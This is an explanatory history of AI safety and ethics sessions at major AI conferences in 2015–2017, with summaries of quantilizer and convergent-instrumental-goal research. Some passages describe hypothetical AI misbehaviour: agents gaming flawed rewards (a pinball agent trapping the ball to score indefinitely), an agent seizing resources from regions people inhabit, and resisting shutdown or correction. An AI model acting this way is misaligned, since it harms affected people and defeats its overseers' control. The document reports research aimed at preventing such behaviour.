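# Early AI safety workshops and sessions at mainstream AI conferences, 2015–2017

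## How was AI research published in 2015, and where did safety stand?

Between 2015 and 2017, the main academic conferences on artificial intelligence (AI) held their first regular workshops and symposia on AI ethics and on making AI systems reliable, fair and understandable to humans. Some of the people behind these events worked on long-term AI safety, which is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems much more capable than those of the day. The first papers motivated by long-term safety also passed full peer review at these conferences during those years. Earlier writing on the subject had appeared mostly in institute reports, books and the proceedings of small specialist meetings, which mainstream AI researchers had little professional reason to read. The change of venue mattered because computer scientists judge research largely by where it appears.

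### Conferences before journals

Most sciences give the highest standing to journal articles. Computer scientists usually publish in conference proceedings, sometimes follow up with a journal version, and judge quality mainly by acceptance at selective conferences, as Halpern and Parkes explained in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (2011). The Computing Research Association gave the reasons in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo for university promotion committees. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article. It received four or five evaluations, while a journal article typically received two or three, and its authors presented it to their peers in person. The drawbacks were tight page limits and little time to polish.

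The memo tied this preference mostly to experimental work. Theorists more often published a full journal version afterward, and Halpern and Parkes noted that conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued in 2009 that the conference system made researchers work to deadlines and split the field into too many meetings. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), written as guidance for the same association, still ranks peer-reviewed conferences on a par with journals or above them.

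Five conferences matter for the events of 2015–2017:

- AAAI is the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and covers the whole field. Its January 2015 meeting accepted 539 of 1,991 submissions, according to Koenig, Bonet and colleagues (2015), in *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*.
- IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, is equally broad and dates from 1969. IJCAI met every second year until 2015 and has met annually since 2016.
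- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, deals with programs that learn from data. Its organisers describe ICML (2016) as the leading international conference on that subject.
- NIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS since 2018), is the other large machine learning conference. It first met in Denver in November 1987, as Caltech Magazine's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* recounts.
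- UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, is a smaller meeting. UAI (2016) covered the representation of knowledge, learning and reasoning under uncertainty.

### From submission to proceedings

The main track is the most prestigious part of such a conference. A group of researchers called the programme committee selects the track's papers by full peer review, and the conference publishes them in its proceedings.

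ICML 2016 is a typical case. Authors had until 5 February to submit up to eight pages, not counting references. Authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other, so papers were submitted without names. Three reviewers read each paper. In late March authors saw the reviews and, under ICML's *Style and author instructions* (2016), could respond in up to 5,000 characters. Decisions followed on 24 April. The programme chairs reported in ICML's *The 33rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2016) that they accepted 322 of 1,320 submissions, or about 24 per cent. Each accepted paper received a 15-minute talk, a poster and a place in the published proceedings.

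The standard for acceptance mattered as much as the rate. ICML's *Call for Papers* (2016) required "significant novel results", theoretical or empirical. Its criteria included how far those results had been objectively established and what scientific or technological impact they might have. A worry about future machines would not meet that standard unless its author turned it into a theorem, an algorithm or an experiment.

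NIPS published a fuller account of its own procedure. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, describe how 100 area chairs, senior researchers who each oversaw some 20 to 30 papers, and 3,242 reviewers dealt with 2,425 submissions. The reviewers began by looking through the list of papers and bidding for those they wanted to read. Software then scored every pairing of paper and reviewer as

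score = b × (s_affinity + s_subject)

Here s_affinity, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the paper's text matches the reviewer's academic profile. The term s_subject, also between 0 and 1, compares the subject areas that the author and reviewer selected, and b, between 0.25 and 1, reflects the bid. The area chair picked one senior reviewer for each paper by hand, and the software assigned five more.

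Reviewers scored technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning the top 30 per cent of submissions. Authors then wrote rebuttals, which changed the scores very little. After the reviewers discussed the paper, area chairs working in pairs made the decision. They accepted 568 papers, about 23 per cent, and the programme chairs chose 45 of those for talks.

Matching papers to reviewers is probably the step most likely to go wrong for a paper on an unfamiliar subject. 278 papers received no more than two positive bids from reviewers. When bids were scarce, the software had to rely on reviewers' past work and the subject areas they had selected, so a paper on a subject few reviewers had published on would tend to go to specialists in the nearest established area. Shah and colleagues found no sign that the accepted papers favoured any research area, but they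 could only compare areas that the conference already recognised.

Chance also plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In 2014 the NIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. They found that rerunning the review process would have changed about half of the accepted papers, and in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) they attributed this to reviewers' subjective judgements. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with much the same result. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of how the field regards a subject, much weaker than acceptances over several years and at several conferences.

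### Workshops, symposia and preprints

A workshop is a one-day or two-day meeting attached to a conference, and its own organisers choose the papers. They submit a proposal to the conference and are then fairly free to run the workshop as they choose. The timetable that ICML (2016) suggested to workshop organisers left two weeks between the paper deadline and the decisions, compared with eleven weeks for the main track.

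The conferences wanted workshops to differ from the main track. In its call for proposals, NIPS (2015) asked for an "informal forum" and encouraged controversial issues and open problems. It preferred workshops that set aside time for discussion and mixed NIPS regulars with outsiders. This suited AI safety, which had more open problems than results and some researchers outside universities. NIPS did not pay speakers' travel costs, but it noted that some organisers had found outside funding. AAAI's 2016 workshops were small, with 25 to 65 participants each, according to *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (2016).

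Workshop papers count for much less than main-track papers when a researcher applies for a job or a promotion, and many are never archived. ICML barred authors from submitting work they had already published, but made an exception for papers from workshops "without proceedings", giving its own workshops and those of NIPS as examples. An author could therefore try out an idea at a workshop and later submit the same paper to a main track. AAAI's press, by contrast, published the papers of the 2015 ethics workshop as a numbered technical report with an ISBN (Walsh 2015, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*), so those papers were archived, but without main-track review.

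The NIPS symposium was a newer format. NIPS (2015) announced, "as an experiment", up to three parallel symposia on the afternoon and evening of 10 December 2015, with room for about 1,200 people. Each was to cover one broad theme of interest to the main conference audience, and the organisers recommended invited speakers. A symposium talk therefore reached many more people than a workshop talk, and the conference gave some endorsement to a theme by choosing it. That endorsement did not extend to any particular piece of research, because speakers were invited and submitted no paper for review.

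A preprint is a paper that its authors post online, in this field nearly always on the server arXiv. Moderators there screen for obviously unsuitable material, but nobody reviews the argument. Anyone can read and cite a preprint at once, and ICML accepted submissions that had already appeared as preprints. Many papers went through two or three of these forms, so readers of safety papers from these years need to check which version, if any, passed main-track review.

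### Safety research before 2015

Long-term AI safety had a literature by 2015, but little of it had appeared in the main conference tracks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published much of its work as in-house technical reports. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the risk from advanced AI in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Other papers went to the conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a small annual meeting for researchers trying to build machines with broad, human-like abilities. At its 2008 meeting, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", which argues that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it.

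The field's leaders had looked at the subject once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI page on the panel lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. Separate groups considered long-term concerns about control, shorter-term challenges, and ethical and legal questions. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

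Their interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, is mostly reassuring. The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group on long-term concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly. These leading researchers therefore supported some safety research, although they rejected the main reason that safety researchers gave for doing it.

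The panel presented its findings in a one-hour session at IJCAI in July 2009, and a 2012 Springer book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, reprinted the interim report. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces that long-running study of AI's effects on society back to the panel. None of this gave researchers a regular place to submit safety papers.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. He also recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck members as alarmist. Five years later he saw a change of mood among "a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributed mainly to machine perception starting to work. This is one insider's impression, though he was well placed to compare the two periods.

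The subject also became a matter of public debate in 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave warnings that newspapers around the world repeated. Koenig and colleagues record that when AAAI met in January 2015, the organisers of its public events found the talks on the future of AI timely because of the recent press coverage. Later that year, the organisers of a symposium at NIPS urged machine learning researchers to engage with the public discussion.

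The main sessions on ethics, social impact, reliability, interpretability and fairness at these conferences over the next three years were as follows.

| Date | Conference | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2015 | AAAI-15 | Austin | Workshop: Artificial Intelligence and Ethics |
| July 2015 | ICML 2015 | Lille | Workshop: Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning |
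| 10 December 2015 | NIPS 2015 | Montréal | Symposium: Algorithms Among Us |
| 13 February 2016 | AAAI-16 | Phoenix | Workshop: AI, Ethics and Society |
| 23 June 2016 | ICML 2016 | New York | Workshop: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 23 June 2016 | ICML 2016 | New York | Workshop: Human Interpretability in Machine Learning |
| July 2016 | IJCAI-16 | New York | Workshop: Ethics for Artificial Intelligence |
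| December 2016 | NIPS 2016 | Barcelona | Symposium: Machine Learning and the Law |
| December 2016 | NIPS 2016 | Barcelona | Workshop: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| December 2016 | NIPS 2016 | Barcelona | Workshop: Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems |
| 4 February 2017 | AAAI-17 | San Francisco | Workshop: AI, Ethics and Society |
| August 2017 | ICML 2017 | Sydney | Workshop: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
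| August 2017 | ICML 2017 | Sydney | Workshop: Human Interpretability in Machine Learning |
| 7 December 2017 | NIPS 2017 | Long Beach | Symposium: Interpretable Machine Learning |
| December 2017 | NIPS 2017 | Long Beach | Workshop: Aligned Artificial Intelligence |

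## What happened at the ethics workshops of AAAI and IJCAI?

AAAI held an ethics workshop each year from 2015 to 2017, and IJCAI held one in 2016. All four covered long-term AI safety alongside subjects such as care robots, law or the teaching of ethics, but the share given to safety varied widely. Safety was a minor topic at AAAI in Austin in 2015. In 2016 it filled more than half of the day at AAAI in Phoenix and most of the afternoon at IJCAI in New York. It took a smaller share at AAAI in San Francisco in 2017.

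### Austin, January 2015

The workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics met on 25 January 2015. *Reports on the 2015 AAAI workshop series* (Albrecht, Beck and colleagues, 2015) lists it among 16 workshops at the AAAI conference. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, edited the proceedings. Louise Dennis of the University of Liverpool gave a talk and later described the day in the university's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*.

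By her account, much of the day was about machine ethics, meaning how a computer should act when moral considerations conflict and how its designers can make it take them into account. Nearly all the talks on moral dilemmas used a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A train is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one person instead. The speakers asked what changes when a computer makes the decision or advises the bystander. Marco Guerini, Fabio Pianesi and Oliviero Stock asked whether the computer may lie, for example by hiding that someone is on the second track. Others asked at what point people trust a computer so much that they stop using their own judgement.

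Michael and Susan Anderson considered a case closer to daily practice, in which a patient at home stops taking medication and a care system has to decide how serious the lapse must be before it tells a health-care professional. They proposed a program that learns from examples and is then given an "ethical Turing test", in which a board of ethicists decides the same cases. The program uses the ethicists' explanations to correct its principles.

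Dennis and her co-authors, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield, wanted proof that a robot would follow its ethical rules. Winfield had earlier built a robot that will collide with a person to stop that person from falling into a hole. It discards every option in which it avoids the person, because all of those end with the person in the hole. The Liverpool group turned this filter into a general interface in which a programmer states ethical priorities. They then used model checking, a technique that examines every state a program can reach, to prove that the filter applied the priorities as the programmer intended. The proof does not show that the priorities are right. Audience members doubted that a separate ethical layer could work in more complex situations, but they liked the point that people must *know* that a machine behaves ethically. This is close to what the 2009 AAAI panel had wanted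 from verification research.

Long-term safety came up in a disagreement about design. Many participants preferred a machine that gives every option a single score, its utility, and picks the highest. Dennis noted that, during training, such a machine might avoid situations in which a human trainer would force it to make lower-scoring choices. The workshop paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares of MIRI and three co-authors, dealt with this problem. One of the co-authors, Stuart Armstrong, had another paper at that year's AAAI workshops, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). The participants also discussed the economic effects of computing and Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on autonomous weapons.

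### Phoenix, February 2016

The second workshop, titled AI, Ethics, and Society, met on 13 February 2016. Its proceedings, listed in the publication index rankdblp, had seven editors, including Walsh, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook), Sven Koenig and Blai Bonet. Koenig and Bonet had co-chaired the programme of the whole AAAI conference the year before, as Koenig and colleagues record. The subject therefore had the support of prominent AI researchers, although editing a workshop volume does not imply agreement with its papers.

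The schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) divides the day into two halves. The morning had seven talks and six posters by researchers who had submitted papers or been invited. Benjamin Kuipers spoke on human-like morality for robots, and Joanna Bryson argued that "patiency", the status of a being that others can wrong, "is not a virtue" in AI design. Poster topics included teaching values to machines through stories and teaching ethics to students through E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". Eleven of these thirteen contributions appear in the proceedings, and judging by their titles, roughly half concern very capable or dangerous future systems.

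In the afternoon, under the heading "AI & Safety", researchers presented projects funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies. Several of the projects concerned existing AI systems. The institute's own report, *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (Conn, 2016), describes a talk by Fuxin Li on changes to an image that no human would notice but that make a recognition system misidentify it. Benjamin Rubinstein showed how small changes to one face can make a system mistake it for someone else's. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, joined the closing panel, where speakers worried that designers might misuse AI and that hackers might turn a good system to harmful uses. Judy Goldsmith asked from the audience whether an AI should be able to feel pain.

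Conn calls the event the "AI, Ethics, and Safety Workshop", while the institute's schedule uses both "Safety" and "Society". The discrepancy matters because the afternoon, which best fitted the word "safety", was mainly talks on projects that one funder had chosen, and none of those talks appears in the proceedings. The published safety papers came from the morning, and the two most mathematical were from MIRI.

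### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, presented "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". She started from the expected utility maximizer, the usual theoretical model of a rational agent. It uses a utility function to give every outcome a number, and always takes the action with the highest expected number. The danger comes from what the function leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. The more options such a system can search, the more likely it is to find one that scores very well for reasons its operators would hate.

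Taylor's alternative also needs a distribution of actions, γ, that the operators trust. For example, γ might weight each action by how likely a human would be to take it in the same position. A quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its weight in γ. With q = 1, it imitates the human. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that have some probability under γ.

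Leaving aside ties at the cut-off, the probability that a quantilizer takes an action a is

Q(a) = γ(a) / q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and that the utility function ignores, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives

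expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of imitating the trusted distribution. The inequality holds for every possible cost function, so it applies even if the operators do not know which costs they forgot to specify.

If a human would take a disastrous action once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take one with probability at most 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, or once in 100 decisions. It reaches that rate only if all the disastrous actions score in the top tenth. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, the rate stays at one in 1,000. A maximizer has no such limit. If the highest-scoring action is disastrous, it takes that action every time. Lowering q weakens the quantilizer's protection. At q = 0.01 the bound is 0.1, and at q = 0.001 it is 1, which provides no protection.

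Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best possible agent of this cautious kind. If an agent makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, it exceeds the bound under a cost function that assigns all the harm to that action. A quantilizer raises the probability of the best actions to exactly that limit, which is the most an agent can do within the bound.

In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon proposed "satisficing", which means accepting any action that is good enough. A standard objection is that building a maximizer to do the job is also good enough. A quantilizer would rarely build one if γ gives that action very little probability.

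The guarantee has several weaknesses, and MIRI acknowledged the main ones when it announced the paper. The guarantee depends on γ. If ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, the base cost is already high, and a limit of ten times that cost gives little protection. The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely, and for three decisions the factor is 1,000. If the harm comes from a combination of three steps, a base cost of 0.001 for the whole sequence therefore allows certain disaster. Applying the method once to whole plans would bring the factor back to 10, but the agent would need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

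*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, adds the practical worry that an operator who lowers q will seem to get better and better performance, with rising risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also finds no special reason why a quantilizer that improves itself or builds new agents would preserve the quantilizing rule. Taylor's answer to the problem of delegation applies here only if γ makes such redesigns rare, so the force of this objection depends on the choice of γ.

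*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examined when quantilization is worth using. It split an agent's true performance into the reward its designer wrote down and a hidden remainder. Taylor's guarantee applies when the remainder has an upper limit, so that actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If the remainder has only a lower limit, either plain maximizing or plain imitation offers a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation offers a guarantee.

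Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In one, a car between two hills received reward for being far to the right, although its real task was to reach the finish quickly. The maximizing agent parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot received reward for leaning forward, and the maximizing agent leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which the maximizing agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agent in all three tasks, but the results were weaker against plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation on the hopping robot, while quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee held only for pinball, so the theory was poor at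 predicting where the method would help.

Quantilization had some influence on later research. Tom Everitt and colleagues adapted it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for agents that sometimes observe a false reward. Their agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward passes a threshold. If 5 of 100 such states have false rewards, the agent gets a truly good state at least 95 per cent of the time, whereas a maximizer might go directly to a false one. Yet *When to use quantilization*, an essay that ranks the method among the best innovations in AI safety, says the field paid it too little attention. *MONA* (2025) gives a likely reason, which is that the right quantile and distribution are hard to choose.

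Best-of-N sampling, a common technique for language models, has a similar structure. One model writes N answers, and a second model scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as before, so N corresponds to 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the corresponding weakness. When the scores are accurate only for typical answers, the technique favors answers that were scored too high. The paper proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers.

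### Convergent instrumental goals

In the other MIRI paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to put Omohundro's 2008 argument about self-protection and resources into mathematical form. They built a model and proved a version of the claim about resources in it.

Their universe consists of separate regions. An agent spends resources to act in each region, and some actions yield new resources that it can spend elsewhere. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region, and it chooses the best plan available. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan still takes resources from such a region if the agent can extract them without a permanent loss and they let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them.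 The result also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

They illustrated this with a toy universe of bits, in which an agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another bit. If it does not care about one region and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it destroys all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it does care, it rearranges the region to suit itself and leaves at most one zero. People living there with other preferences would lose in both cases.

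The model is also relevant to the hope that advanced machines would find it useful to trade with humans, because its agent trades only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their theorems are not difficult and would look trivial to anyone who already agreed with Omohundro. The theorems are useful because they make the assumptions explicit, and some of those assumptions are strong. The agent finds the best plan with unlimited computation, which no real system has. It also exists outside its universe, so the model represents self-preservation only crudely. Applying the theorem to Earth requires the empirical claim that an agent would gain more resources by taking the planet's than it would use in taking them, which the paper supports with rough figures for sunlight and biomass. The theorems also do not show that developers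 will build agents that maximize a fixed utility function. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad includes the paper in a line of such theorems and disputes that they support the fear of power-seeking AI.

### Walsh's case against a singularity

Conn judged Walsh's talk the most controversial in Phoenix. Walsh set out his argument in a preprint a week later. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) defined the technological singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon far exceeds that of humans. Walsh was sure that machines would surpass people, and he expected this in 30 or 40 years, but he gave six reasons to doubt the runaway growth.

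Two of the arguments concern what would start rapid self-improvement. The first is that although computers are much faster than brains, a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. The second is that there is no reason to think human intelligence, one point on a range that starts with the cockroach, is the threshold beyond which machines improve themselves rapidly. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied that the claim about dogs is speculation, because nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training. He added that human-level intelligence may be special for a mathematical reason, since a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation that a universal computer can. This second reply seems weak, because it would apply equally to a very slow person and doesn't address skill in designing AI.

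Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's own ability. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning had made great progress in recognising speech and images but had done nothing to improve the learning algorithms themselves, which human researchers had improved with difficulty. People, too, learn a new skill far more easily than they learn to learn better. In the talk he gave the example of foreign languages, which are as hard to learn as ever. Yampolskiy answered that a machine better than humans at everything would also be better at AI research, and would improve its successors if improvement was possible. He still considered Walsh's objection probably the strongest of the six. However, Walsh's evidence came from systems that weren't built to do AI research, so it is of little use in judging systems that can.

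The dispute about diminishing returns is mathematical. If each generation of a machine improves by half as much as the one before, the gains might be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These never add up to more than 1, so the machine never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … . This shows that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, but the series grows extremely slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million steps, so it doesn't answer Walsh's doubt about *exponential* growth. Yampolskiy's more relevant reply is that as the machine becomes more capable, its later discoveries might be worth more than its earlier ones.

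Walsh's last two arguments were that physical laws, and perhaps undiscovered laws of complex systems, limit any intelligence, and that some problems are unsolvable or intractable for any computer. Yampolskiy agreed that limits exist but thought they might be too far off to matter, and added that a machine could be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also found Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" and cited Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a human.

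Audience members in Phoenix objected loudly during and after Walsh's talk. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made them laugh by pointing out that Walsh's claim that a singularity might not happen was compatible with their claim that it might. He concluded that research and planning made sense as long as nobody was sure. Walsh himself forecast that machines would surpass humans within decades. If he is right, his six arguments affect how much time people will have to correct mistakes, but safety research is still needed. The MIRI papers did not depend on whether a singularity happens either, since the bound on quantilizers and the theorems on resources apply regardless of how an agent acquired its abilities.

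### New York and San Francisco

Walsh gave the argument again on 9 July 2016, at the IJCAI workshop on Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in New York. The organisers were Michael Wooldridge, Peter Millican and Paula Boddington of Oxford and Christopher Megone of Leeds. According to the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, they believed much of the debate about AI's dangers had taken place "in a scientific vacuum", without drawing on the experience of working AI researchers. The ten-member programme committee included Russell and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel.

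The morning covered existing or imminent technology. The University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York* include early findings by Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Bryson that people understand a robot better when they can see how it selects its actions. Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan used automated trading as a test case for regulating autonomous software. Ugo Pagallo recommended special zones like Japan's, with lighter legal rules for robots, to find out which rules were needed.

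After lunch the talks were about superintelligence, and the speakers disagreed about whether it was a proper subject. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued that talk of uncontrollable AI misleads the public and might hold back research. They said people hear "autonomy", imagine something like human autonomy, and overlook the humans who design and deploy every system. Walsh spoke next, then Soares, who discussed how a machine might learn what to value from examples. Soares warned that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Federico Pistono and Yampolskiy considered people who might build a harmful AI on purpose. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig spoke last and rejected the aim of controlling a superintelligence. He thought that trying to control it could itself cause the catastrophe, and that the real problem was the political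 one of how to coexist peacefully. This was probably the widest range of opinion on long-term safety at any of the four workshops.

The third AAAI workshop met in San Francisco on 4 February 2017. Walsh chaired the organising committee, whose other members were Boddington, Bryson, Goldsmith, Kuipers and Miles Brundage of Oxford. UNSW's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* lists ten contributed talks and an invited lecture by Milind Tambe on using AI for social good. Most of the talks were again about machine ethics. The Andersons, for instance, presented an implementation of the method they had described in Austin. Long-term safety got less attention than in Phoenix, but "The Off Switch", by Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, examined whether a machine would let people turn it off.

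The day ended with a panel on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. Walsh chaired the panel, and the speakers were Vincent Conitzer, Russell and Matthias Scheutz. The subject was relevant to both groups that had shared these programmes since 2015, because a care robot and a superintelligence would both need to act on human values. Scheutz and two colleagues had given a more sceptical talk that afternoon, in which they asked whether value alignment was the way to keep systems accountable.

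Employment and weapons were less prominent than the organisers' announcements implied. Both were suggested topics in 2016 and 2017, but no contributed talk at the AAAI workshops in those years had either in its title. In Phoenix, they came up at the end of Walsh's talk on the singularity.

IJCAI discussed the future of AI again in August 2017, in a panel called "AI in 2027". According to AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), Maria Gini asked four researchers, including Koenig, which AI technologies would be widely used in ten years, which would still be only promising, and what AI research would look like. None of these questions was specifically about ethics or safety.

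## Why did NIPS hold a symposium on societal impacts in 2015?

NIPS held a symposium on the societal impacts of machine learning because some of its leading researchers wanted to join a public argument about AI that was going on without them. The organisers also wanted a way to cover themes too large for the ordinary programme. The symposium, "Algorithms Among Us", took place in Montréal on 10 December 2015. Its announcement listed privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main subjects, but two-thirds of the scheduled time went to human-level AI and longer-term questions.

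### From a banquet to a symposium

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for a rumoured £400 million. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he began to compare AI research to summoning a demon. The people who had built the latest systems for recognising speech and objects found the comparison ridiculous, but the public remained worried.

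At the banquet after NIPS 2014, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, and a few colleagues discussed what the controversy might do to their research. They disagreed about which issues mattered most, and Lawrence was mainly concerned with data and privacy. But they all agreed that researchers should take part in the debate, because if the people who had developed the methods stayed silent, others would speak for them.

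Lawrence was in a good position to act on this. He had been a programme chair in 2014, and NeurIPS's *2015 Organizing Committee* (2015) lists him and Corinna Cortes as the general chairs for 2015. Separately, a few big topics threatened to dominate that year's conference, mainly deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The committee responded by reviving symposia, which NIPS had held in Vancouver and dropped when it moved to Lake Tahoe. Kreiman (2016), who organised one of the other symposia in Montréal, called the format a novelty, and it probably was for many attendees.

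Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan proposed "Algorithms Among Us", and the committee chose it as one of three symposia. The others were on deep learning and on "Brains, Minds and Machines" (NIPS, 2015). All three ran at the same time, so they competed for an audience. Kreiman estimated that 600 of the more than 4,000 people at the conference were in his room. Stephanie Hyland attended "Algorithms Among Us" and reported a large crowd in *NIPS 2015 by the day* (2015), but gave no figure.

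NIPS held the symposium because the committee needed a place for broad themes and the researchers at the banquet were worried about how outsiders saw their field. Neither reason had much to do with long-term safety as a research subject. The safety content came from the people who put the programme together.

### The announcement and the programme

The three organisers were established academics. Conn (2015) notes in *NIPS Symposium 2015* that Osborne, at Oxford, had already run three NIPS workshops and studied how computerisation affects jobs. Weller worked on probabilistic models at Cambridge after a career in finance. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, had a book, *The Technological Singularity*, due out that year.

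The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the symposium. Richard Mallah of the institute helped to set it up, and Viktoriya Krakovna and Ariel Conn helped with the organising and the web page. Osborne, Shanahan and two of the speakers, Thomas Dietterich and Erik Brynjolfsson, had already commented on *Research priorities*, a research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark that accompanied an open letter from the institute in January 2015.

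The organisers asked machine learning researchers to consider the "present and future consequences" of their work, according to the announcement reproduced in Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015). They also wanted to protect the field, which they said had to engage with public discourse "so as not to become the victim of it", as they believed genetic engineering had. Hyland was delighted that the field was discussing these matters at all, but she too noticed an element of self-preservation. The organisers promised to pay particular attention to technical research that might help with the problems.

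CSER's *Algorithms Among Us*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the full timetable:

| Time | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00–15:50 | Talks: overview, economics, law | Dietterich, Brynjolfsson, Ian Kerr |
| 15:50–16:30 | Panel: near-term issues | Dietterich, Brynjolfsson, Kerr, Finale Doshi-Velez, Lawrence, Cynthia Dwork |
| 17:00–18:00 | Panel: human-level AI, "if, how, and when?" | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg, Dietterich |
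| 19:00–19:40 | Talks: longer-term issues | Bostrom, Percy Liang |
| 19:40–21:00 | Panel: research priorities for beneficial AI | LeCun, Ng, Bostrom, Dwork, Liang, Mallah, Legg, Dietterich |

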